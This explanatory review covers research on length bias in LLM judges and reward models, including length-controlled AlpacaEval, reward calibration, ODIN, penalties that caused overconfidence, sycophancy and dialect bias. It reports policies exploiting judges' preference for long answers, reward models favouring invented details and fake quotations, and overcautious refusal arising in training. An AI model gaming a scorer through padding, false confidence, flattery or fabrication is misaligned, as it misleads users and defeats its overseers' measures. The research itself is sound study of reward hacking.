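People may still have been right to choose the longer answers. A longer answer often contains more information, and someone who asks for an explanation may well want it.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split quality, as a judge perceives it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text could not be predicted from the question. They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

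They tested this by having GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and then judge them against its ordinary answers:

- Repeating the ordinary answer three times added length but no information, and the repeated version won less than half the time.
- Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, as did illogical and toxic ones.
- Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and concise answers lost to them.

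GPT-4 was therefore rewarding information, which usually takes more words, rather than length itself. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

One can read this as evidence that much of what people call length bias is a reasonable preference for content. A scorer that rejects repetition and padding and prefers the more informative answer does much of what we want a quality scorer to do.

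However, entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether anyone needed it. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion, while people preferred a concise reply. Hu and colleagues themselves propose removing the effect of length from evaluation by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Their experiments are limited because GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, and because the team varied desirability through prompts without measuring it separately.

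People's preference for length also depends on the question. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "Explain to me like I'm five", where people usually want a fuller answer, with "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?", where they want a direct one. The paper also reports that, in a collection of forum answers, human ratings followed length more closely on some topics than others.

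A preference for length is right for some prompts, but it is an error when the extra text adds nothing or when the user didn't want what it adds. A correlation between scores and length can't establish bias, because good answers may be longer. A better test is to change the length while keeping the relevant content fixed. Even a preference that is right on average can cause problems in training, because the policy may learn to write long answers to every prompt, including those where people wanted one line.

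### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard for chat models. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average is the model's win rate. The designers did not originally control for answer length because, in the data they had analysed, people also preferred longer answers.

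AlpacaEval's win rate turned out to be easy to game. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told it to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

Their correction asks what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. First, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences:

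P(evaluated model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψ·γ)

Here θ is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions, where γ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

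They first estimate the difficulties using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The second step sets Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and recomputes the probability for every instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

The table works through three instructions for an invented model with θ = −0.5, φ = 1 and *s* = 600 characters.

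| Instruction | Extra characters (Δ) | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win probability | With Δ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 64% | 45% |
| B | 1,200 | 0.96 | 0 | 61% | 38% |
| C | 300 | 0.46 | −0.3 | 42% | 31% |
| Average | | | | 56% | 38% |

This model appears to beat the baseline, but it would clearly lose at equal length. Doubling the extra text from 600 to 1,200 characters adds only 0.2 to the length term.

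With the correction, the baseline model's scores across the three prompts spanned 10 points instead of 41. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes fairly short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell furthest were mostly open ones trained with preference data. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias.

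They used the rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called, as their criterion. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the p-value for the difference was 0.07, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. The voters may also favour long answers, which the team acknowledges by calling the Arena only a silver standard. The higher correlation suggests that the judge's preference for length differed from the voters', but not that the voters had none.

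The method makes several assumptions, some of them questionable:

- **Equal length is the right comparison.** Users receive the answer a model actually writes. If it is longer because it covers more, the correction removes credit for the extra content. Under Hu and colleagues' account, much of the length effect is information.
- **The regression can separate length from quality.** It estimates φ by comparing instructions on which the model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions on which it did not. A model that writes more when it has more to say will look as though it benefited from length. A model that is always longer by a similar amount gives the regression little to compare, so the bias may end up in θ and survive the correction.
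- **Developers don't exploit the correction.** The team cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then blamed the losses on short answers. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A mild penalty on φ reduced this to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the ordinary rate.

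The remaining 10-point range is also ambiguous. The baseline model's concise answers score 41.9% after the correction, compared with 50% for its ordinary answers. The judge may still be biased, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

### Calibrating finished reward models

The AlpacaEval correction uses data on which model wrote each answer and which instruction it answered, and it requires many models' results on the same instructions. During training, a reward model has to score new answers to new prompts, so correcting its length bias requires other methods.

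The simplest correction for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character or token. This amount has to be tuned because reward models use different scales. A penalty of 0.001 per character takes 1 point off a 1,000-character answer, which is a large change if a reward model's scores for a prompt differ by 0.5 but a small one if they differ by 50. This method also assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for either making this assumption or not describing the shape of the bias at all.

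*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses locally weighted regression on a batch of scored answers to estimate the typical score at each length, giving the most weight to answers of nearly that length. It then subtracts the typical score from each answer's score. Suppose an answer of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 800 characters scores 2.6. If answers of those lengths typically score 2.2 and 1.2, the calibrated scores are 0.8 and 1.4, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

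This calibration needs no retraining or new labels, and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

The team also used the calibrated scores to choose preference pairs for training, with two language models and two reward models. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 7 to 10 points higher than with uncalibrated scores, but that measure also corrects for length, so it partly measures what the method was designed to do. Average results on eight standard benchmarks were also 1 to 3 points higher than with uncalibrated scores, but still below those of the models before this training.

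The method's main assumption is that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, calibration removes a real difference in quality. Huang and colleagues recognise this and offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, but the developer has to decide how much to subtract.

### Changing the reward model or its data

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the correction into the reward model. Theirs has two outputs, or heads, one for length and one for quality, and training fits the sum of the two to people's choices. An extra loss pushes the length head's scores to follow answer length and the quality head's scores to be uncorrelated with it:

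loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

ODIN discards the reward model's length head before reinforcement learning. The paper compared policies at matching answer lengths, so that a policy couldn't look better just by writing more. In these comparisons, judged mostly by language models, policies trained with ODIN did better at a given length than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary model. A stronger drift penalty also stopped answers from growing, but it lowered the policy's win rate.

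A more direct approach is to balance the training data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for example, a preferred answer was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. The results varied a great deal:

| Setting | Accuracy before and after balancing | Correlation with length before and after | Policy's win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | not reported |
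| Stack | 70.0% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80.0% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 44% |

On WebGPT, the reward model was barely better than chance after balancing, so most of what it had learned before must have been length. Balancing worked well on Stack. The reward model became less accurate on held-out labels but trained a better policy, whose answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. In RLCD, balancing barely reduced the preference for length.

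Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, add training pairs instead of removing them. They had a language model rewrite answers so that only the length changed, or only the content. If shortening the longer answer reversed a reward model's choice, they added the reversed pair. On pairs of real answers where people had preferred a much shorter one, accuracy rose from 25% to about 50%. But the shorter answer is always correct in that test, so a scorer that always chose it would get 100%, and the test could not reveal overcorrection. Their reward models also scored about 50% on the original RewardBench both before and after the correction, which is no better than guessing. Policies trained with the corrected models nevertheless had much higher length-controlled win rates, but this result needs repeating with better reward models.

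### Overcorrection

Methods that remove the correlation between reward and length also remove any legitimate part of it. Bu and colleagues tested this on WebGPT by separating the pairs in which annotators preferred the longer answer from the rest. They also trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors on other pairs | Policy's average length | Policy's wins and losses |
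|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 19% | 64% | 261 | |
| Balanced data | 59% | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 58% | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63% | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Balanced data and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Some increase was inevitable, because a scorer that ignores length loses the advantage that an ordinary scorer gets on these pairs by favouring long answers. The fall in overall accuracy is also hard to interpret. It shows that length helped predict the annotators' choices, but those choices may have been biased towards long answers.

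The policies provide better evidence. The one trained with balanced data wrote answers shorter than the starting model's 198 tokens and lost far more often than it won, though the judge, GPT-4o, may favour longer text. The one trained with Bu and colleagues' own adaptive method won more often than it lost while writing shorter answers than the ordinary policy, a result that the judge's possible preference for length can't explain.

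The adaptive method also has a length head and a quality head, but it keeps both and adds a third that sets a weight for the length score based on the prompt. Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, while a short one has 1.2 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 2.0 and 1.45, so the long answer wins. With a weight of 0, the short one wins. This seems the right way to treat length in principle, but the weights' validity still depends on the annotators' choices. The team also notes that some combinations of model and data produced no length bias to begin with.

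Some recent reward models overcorrect for length bias and penalize long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school-level mathematics problems. For each problem they collected a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the verbose rewrite.

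None of the five models passed. An older model based on DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length but often chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have introduced the opposite bias.

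A reader might also prefer not to read 477 words on a school problem, so it is reasonable to score the long version somewhat lower, but not below a wrong answer. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes that justified some of the lower scores.

The size and direction of a length bias can depend on the test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models in this study, was the leading model on RewardBench 2, and its scores there still had a correlation of 0.27 with length. A developer who saw only this figure might apply a length penalty and make the model's errors on mathematics worse.

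Fein and colleagues' own correction works on the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. They average this state over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of each answer's state that lies along this direction. If **h** is the state and **p** is the direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected state is

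**h**′ = **h** − (**p**·**h**)**p**

With **p** = (0.6, 0.8) and **h** = (5, 10), the product **p**·**h** is 11, and the corrected state is (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along **p**. Unlike a length penalty, this correction can work on a bias in either direction. It narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers for both the DeBERTa model and the newer ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects finished reward models, and covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

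General accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, although the team's formal test ruled out only a loss of 5 points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Mathematics accuracy with best-of-64 rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models.

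Fein and colleagues also compared their method with Huang and colleagues' calibration, which estimates a single relationship between score and length across all prompts. Best-of-n selection compares answers only within a prompt, where the relationship may differ. Scores and length can be uncorrelated overall even if the longer answer is favoured on one prompt and the shorter one on another. On the AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues' method reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. It outperformed the calibration on both this measure and the length-controlled win rate.

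A developer should therefore test any length correction by comparing responses to the same prompt, using both prompts that call for detail and prompts that call for brevity. A correction that passes may still not be enough, because reward models typically rely on several flawed cues at once, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one can shift the policy towards another.

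## A length penalty that produced overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues call this shift from a corrected bias to another "reward bias substitution". Unlike in ordinary over-optimisation, the correction itself causes the problem, even if the developer optimises only moderately.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality, its length and how confident it sounds, although only quality matters. The policy can write three answers to a prompt:

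| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Score | Score without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

B ranks first on the original score. With length removed, C ranks first, and the quality of the chosen answer falls from 2 to 1. The correction did what the developer wanted, since length no longer affects the score, but the preference for length had kept C, the confident answer, from ranking first. Removing both biases would put A first, while removing only the confidence bias would leave B first.

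The result also depends on the strength of the second bias. If C's confidence added 1.5 to its score instead of 2.5, A would win once length no longer counted, and the same correction would succeed.

### Shorter answers and worse trivia

To see whether this happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The scorer was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model on RewardBench 2. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt (here four) and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The reward included a simple length penalty:

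reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, an answer loses 4 points if it is 50 tokens longer. The team tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, and did four training runs at each value, changing only the random seed between them.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. With each trivia answer, the policies gave an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers against the reference answers.

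| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones (last row, where 50% is chance). A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have called the penalty a success.

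Training on the reward model alone, without the length penalty, left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the damage came from adding the penalty and not from reinforcement learning in general.

The size of the damage is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per run, most of that width must come from differences between the four runs. At λ = 4, accuracy and confidence moved in the same directions as at λ = 8, but the changes were too small to distinguish clearly from noise.

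### Whether confidence took the place of length

The experiment is good evidence that the penalty made the policy worse at trivia, but weaker evidence that the policy had switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence.

Most of the increase in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher stated confidence.

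The proposed mechanism is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages phrases like "I'm not certain, but", and the reward model then gives the more assertive text a higher score. There is evidence for the second step. Fein and colleagues found an overconfidence bias in high-quality reward models, and Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it stated higher confidence. But the team did not measure whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers from these policies. They acknowledge this, and suggest checking whether scores rise with stated confidence among answers of the same length to the same prompt.

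A run with the length penalty and no reward model would also help, but none of the twelve was set up this way. If TriviaQA accuracy fell just as far in such a run, the reward model's higher scores for confident answers could not be the cause. The team did not measure whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy, though they consider this unlikely.

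Other research makes some kind of substitution more plausible. Wang and colleagues (2026), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, audited the same Skywork reward model and found ten attributes that it rewarded but a language-model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy therefore has plenty of other biases to exploit. Miao and colleagues (2025) found that three larger models trained with a similar length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusal. That is almost the opposite of overconfidence, which suggests that a developer can't easily predict which behaviour will replace the corrected one.

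No replication of the experiment or published reply to it appears to exist yet. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related experiment in which two small models were trained on mathematics with GRPO and a length penalty. The researchers had worried that the models would leave important information out of their written reasoning, but on a test with hints, the reasoning became more faithful. The models sometimes took shortcuts, though the researchers found no side effect too concerning. The setting is too different to confirm or refute the TriviaQA result, but the experiment suggests that length penalties aren't always harmful.

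### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies a developer would get with and without it. They look at the change in true reward and at whether any bias other than the corrected one changed.

| Change in true reward | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Harmless substitution |
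| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The first is that the correction may be too strong. Suppose a scorer adds length to quality, and a thorough answer has quality 3 and length 2 while a brief one has quality 2 and length 0. Subtracting length once gives the thorough answer 3 and the brief one 2, which matches their quality. Subtracting it twice gives the thorough answer 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the brief one 2, so the worse answer wins.

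The other possibility is that length was part of what made the answers good. A developer can distinguish the two by repeating the training with weaker corrections. The original correction was too strong if a weaker one beats no correction, but it removed something valuable if none does.

The classification depends on which attributes the developer counts as biases. Lamparth and colleagues treat stated confidence as a bias and TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward, which makes their result a harmful substitution. But before the penalty, confidence carried some information about whether an answer was correct. A developer who counts it as a legitimate attribute for that reason could classify the same results as overcorrection. The policy is equally bad either way, but the developer's next step might differ.

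### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers normally check a correction on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish between success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

The proof uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and quality, as in the example with A, B and C. The correction removes length exactly, and only quality counts as true reward. In the starting policy's answers, all three attributes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the policy is trained to the optimum under a drift penalty of strength β, removing length from the score changes the averages as follows:

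change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation between length and quality) / β

Rewarding length in training also increases whatever tends to accompany length in the policy's answers, and removing that reward removes the increase. If longer answers were usually less confident, the corrected policy will be more confident than the uncorrected one.

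The table applies these formulas at β = 1 to four starting policies adapted from the proof.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

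The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so every test on that set gives the same result in all four. Only the starting policy differs, and the test set contains no information about it. Adding more answers, more kinds of bias or better labels to the set therefore wouldn't distinguish the rows.

In the paper's own version, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls in the second and third rows. The classification counts a change in confidence in either direction, so a correction that made a policy less overconfident and slightly less accurate would count as harmful substitution, which is a rather broad use of the term.

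The proof shows that the outcomes can be indistinguishable, but not how often this happens in practice. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, a developer who knows β can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

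A correction can also change the spread of the scores, which ranking tests don't measure. In one of the paper's examples, removing the length term increases the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41. For training, this is like keeping the old spread and cutting the drift penalty by a fifth. Reporting the standard deviation before and after a correction would show the change and take almost no extra work.

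A developer can distinguish the outcomes by testing the optimised policies. The outcomes are defined by the changes in true reward and in the other biases, so a developer who measures those changes on the two policies' answers can identify the outcome from the table. This is difficult in practice because it requires a trustworthy measure of true reward for newly written answers, which the developer lacked when they decided to use a reward model. They also have to choose which biases to measure, and comparing averages will miss a policy that becomes overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others.

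### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections. The calibration by Huang and colleagues estimates the effect of length from a batch of scores, and the method by Fein and colleagues changes the reward model's internal state. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked one, with and without the corrections.

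Across all AlpacaEval answers, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers best-of-n compares, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table shows this correlation for each reward model, and how often the answers picked after each correction beat those picked without one, controlling for length. A win rate of 50% means the correction made no difference.

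| Reward model | Correlation within a prompt, uncorrected | Correlation within a prompt, calibrated | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, Fein and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
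| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it had the opposite effect and left all five reward models with a preference for longer answers. After calibration, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 picked a correct answer to 67.9% of these problems, down from 71.5%.

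These results support the warning about fixed test sets, because the overall correlation looked excellent even where the chosen answers got worse. They are less informative about substitution, because the team did not measure other biases in the chosen answers and the losses could equally come from overcorrection. Most of the effects are also small, with the calibration's win rates all within two points of 50%.

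The comparison between the two methods needs some caution because Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both this paper and the one that proposed the more successful correction. The team ran the calibration at one untuned strength, although its designers made the strength adjustable. To their credit, they report that their own method produced the lowest win rate in the table.

### Shorter answers that take the user's side

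Length could also be linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language-model judge had marked whether each response endorsed the poster's behavior.

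After controlling for the post and the model, endorsing responses were on average 124 characters (about 20 words) shorter than the others. Explaining to someone why they were wrong takes more words than agreeing with them, so a length penalty could favour sycophantic responses.

The result was different with another measure of sycophancy, in which the models had to give a one-word verdict on the same posts. Models that sided with the poster had written responses only 15 characters shorter, and the 95% interval just included zero. The two measures agreed on 72% of responses, with a kappa of 0.43, so they probably don't capture quite the same construct. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues reported that the direction of the link reversed where human and language-model judges disagreed, but that claim is not in the newest version.

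The training experiment did not confirm the concern. After each policy answered a question, the user asked whether it was sure. The policies then changed 58% of their correct answers to wrong ones at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, with no significant differences. The model had changed 65% of its correct answers before any training, so the penalty may have had little room to make this worse.

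### The survey of 30 papers and the cost of better evidence

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and concluded that none reported enough evidence to meet the survey's standard for success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these, the corrections by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, comes from the new best-of-n tests. Another 12 found that true reward improved in the optimised policy, but did not report how a stated list of other biases changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the optimised policy's confidence.

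The corrections may still have succeeded in all 12 works with improved policies. A developer who mainly cares about true reward might reasonably accept a side effect if the policy is better overall, provided that the measure of true reward is sound. But if that measure is an LLM judge that also favors confident answers, its scores could rise when the policy has only become more assertive.

No paper can meet this standard completely, either. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but they accept that this can only rule out substitution among the biases a developer tracks. A policy could still have moved towards untracked biases, such as invented details or triple spaces. The choice of measures also matters, since in their own experiment a developer using only MMLU and the sycophancy test would have missed the problem that appeared on TriviaQA.

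They recommend testing each correction on at least two different starting policies, using best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run. This is affordable for small models. Each of their experiments used either a single rented graphics processor or paid access to a model, and the AlpacaEval test needed only about 33,000 answers from a model with 1 billion parameters. Costs would be much higher for a large model, especially if people had to judge the answers.

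Best-of-n sampling may also miss problems that appear only with more optimisation, because even best-of-64 moves a policy by at most 3.2 nats. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore treat a good best-of-n result as a first check and follow it with a short training run.

It is also unclear how far the overconfidence result applies to other systems, because it comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters for 600 steps. A larger model might keep its factual accuracy under the same penalty, or longer training might do more damage.

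## Dialect and social group effects in reward models

A reward model can work less well for some groups than for others. It may predict one group's judgements less accurately, for example because its training data contain little text in that group's dialect. Or it may predict its annotators' judgements well, but the annotators come from too few groups, which makes their judgements a flawed criterion. Collecting more text in a dialect could help with the first problem, but not with the second if the people labelling that text have different preferences from the people who speak the dialect.

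### Seventeen reward models and African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle it. They removed items containing code from the original RewardBench and used fixed rules to rewrite the prompt and both answers of the remaining 1,843 items into the dialect. Ten rules change the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten change the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

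All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten items. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Since guessing would get 50%, the models lost about a seventh of their advantage over chance.

Language models that answer questions lose about as much accuracy in African American Language as reward models do. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave eight question-answering models, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in both dialects and found accuracy 1.5 to 5.7 points lower in African American Language. Developers build reward models from language models, so part of the reward models' loss may come from the underlying model rather than the preference data.

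Mire and colleagues also compared the scores each answer received in mainstream English and in the dialect. Their effect size is positive if a model tends to score the mainstream version higher and negative if it tends to score the dialect version higher. On the rewritten RewardBench answers, all 17 models had positive effect sizes, from 0.44 to 1.03. If the effect size is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences are normally distributed, the mainstream version scored higher in 67% to 85% of pairs.

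The reward models' preference for mainstream answers depended little on the dialect of the prompt. The average effect size in favour of a mainstream answer was 0.62 when the prompt was in mainstream English and 0.57 when it was in African American Language. No model preferred answers in African American Language when the prompt was in that dialect, as it would have if it rewarded matching the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues conclude that training with these models would steer conversations towards mainstream English.

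### Dialect or unnatural text

A second comparison in the same paper points the other way. It uses 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets in African American Language that people had translated into mainstream English. Of the 17 models, 11 tended to score the dialect version higher, nine of them significantly. The table shows six of the models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on original RewardBench items | Change after rewriting | Effect size, rule-based pairs | Effect size, human-written pairs |
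|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79% | −2 points | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 80% | −4 points | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% | −4 points | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 82% | −7 points | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 74% | −5 points | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 70% | −6 points | 0.44 | 0.34 |

One explanation is that the rules produce unnatural text. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also ran a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American Language. Its average estimate was 39% for the human-written dialect texts but only 10% for the rewritten RewardBench answers, up from 6% before rewriting. The mainstream translations of the tweets scored 19%,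 higher than the rewritten answers. The classifier was trained on Twitter data, so it may rate any tweet as closer to the dialect than an AI assistant's answer, but the rules clearly raised the answers' average only slightly.

The two sets of pairs also differ in which version came first. The RewardBench pairs were made by rewriting mainstream text into the dialect, while the human-written pairs were made by translating dialect text into mainstream English. A scorer that gave rewritten text lower scores, regardless of dialect, would therefore appear biased against the dialect on the first set and in favour of it on the second, which is roughly what happened. This can't be the whole explanation, because six models scored mainstream English higher on both sets.

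The human-written pairs came without prompts, so each model had to score a tweet as the answer to an empty prompt, which is unlike its normal task. The three models that favoured the dialect most strongly were all trained with DPO, so their score for a text is how much preference training raised its probability. Their preference may reflect how this kind of score behaves on unprompted tweets more than it reflects dialect.

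Mire and colleagues also measured, on the same texts, the correlation between a text's score and how closely it resembles the dialect. By this measure, nine of the 17 models were biased against the dialect. For five models, the two measures gave opposite results. The paired comparison is the better test, because tweets that resemble the dialect more closely may also differ in subject.

The preference for mainstream English on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence of a bias against the dialect as people actually write it. A useful control would be to make a similar number of changes unrelated to dialect, such as spelling mistakes, and check whether the scores fall as far.

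The drop in accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a general penalty on rewritten text would lower the scores of both answers in a pair together and so can't produce it. Across the 17 models, those with a stronger preference for mainstream English did not lose more accuracy (the correlation is about −0.2). But rewriting could also blur the difference between a good answer and a bad one. The test assumes that the better answer is still better after rewriting, and Mire and colleagues checked this on only a limited number of examples.

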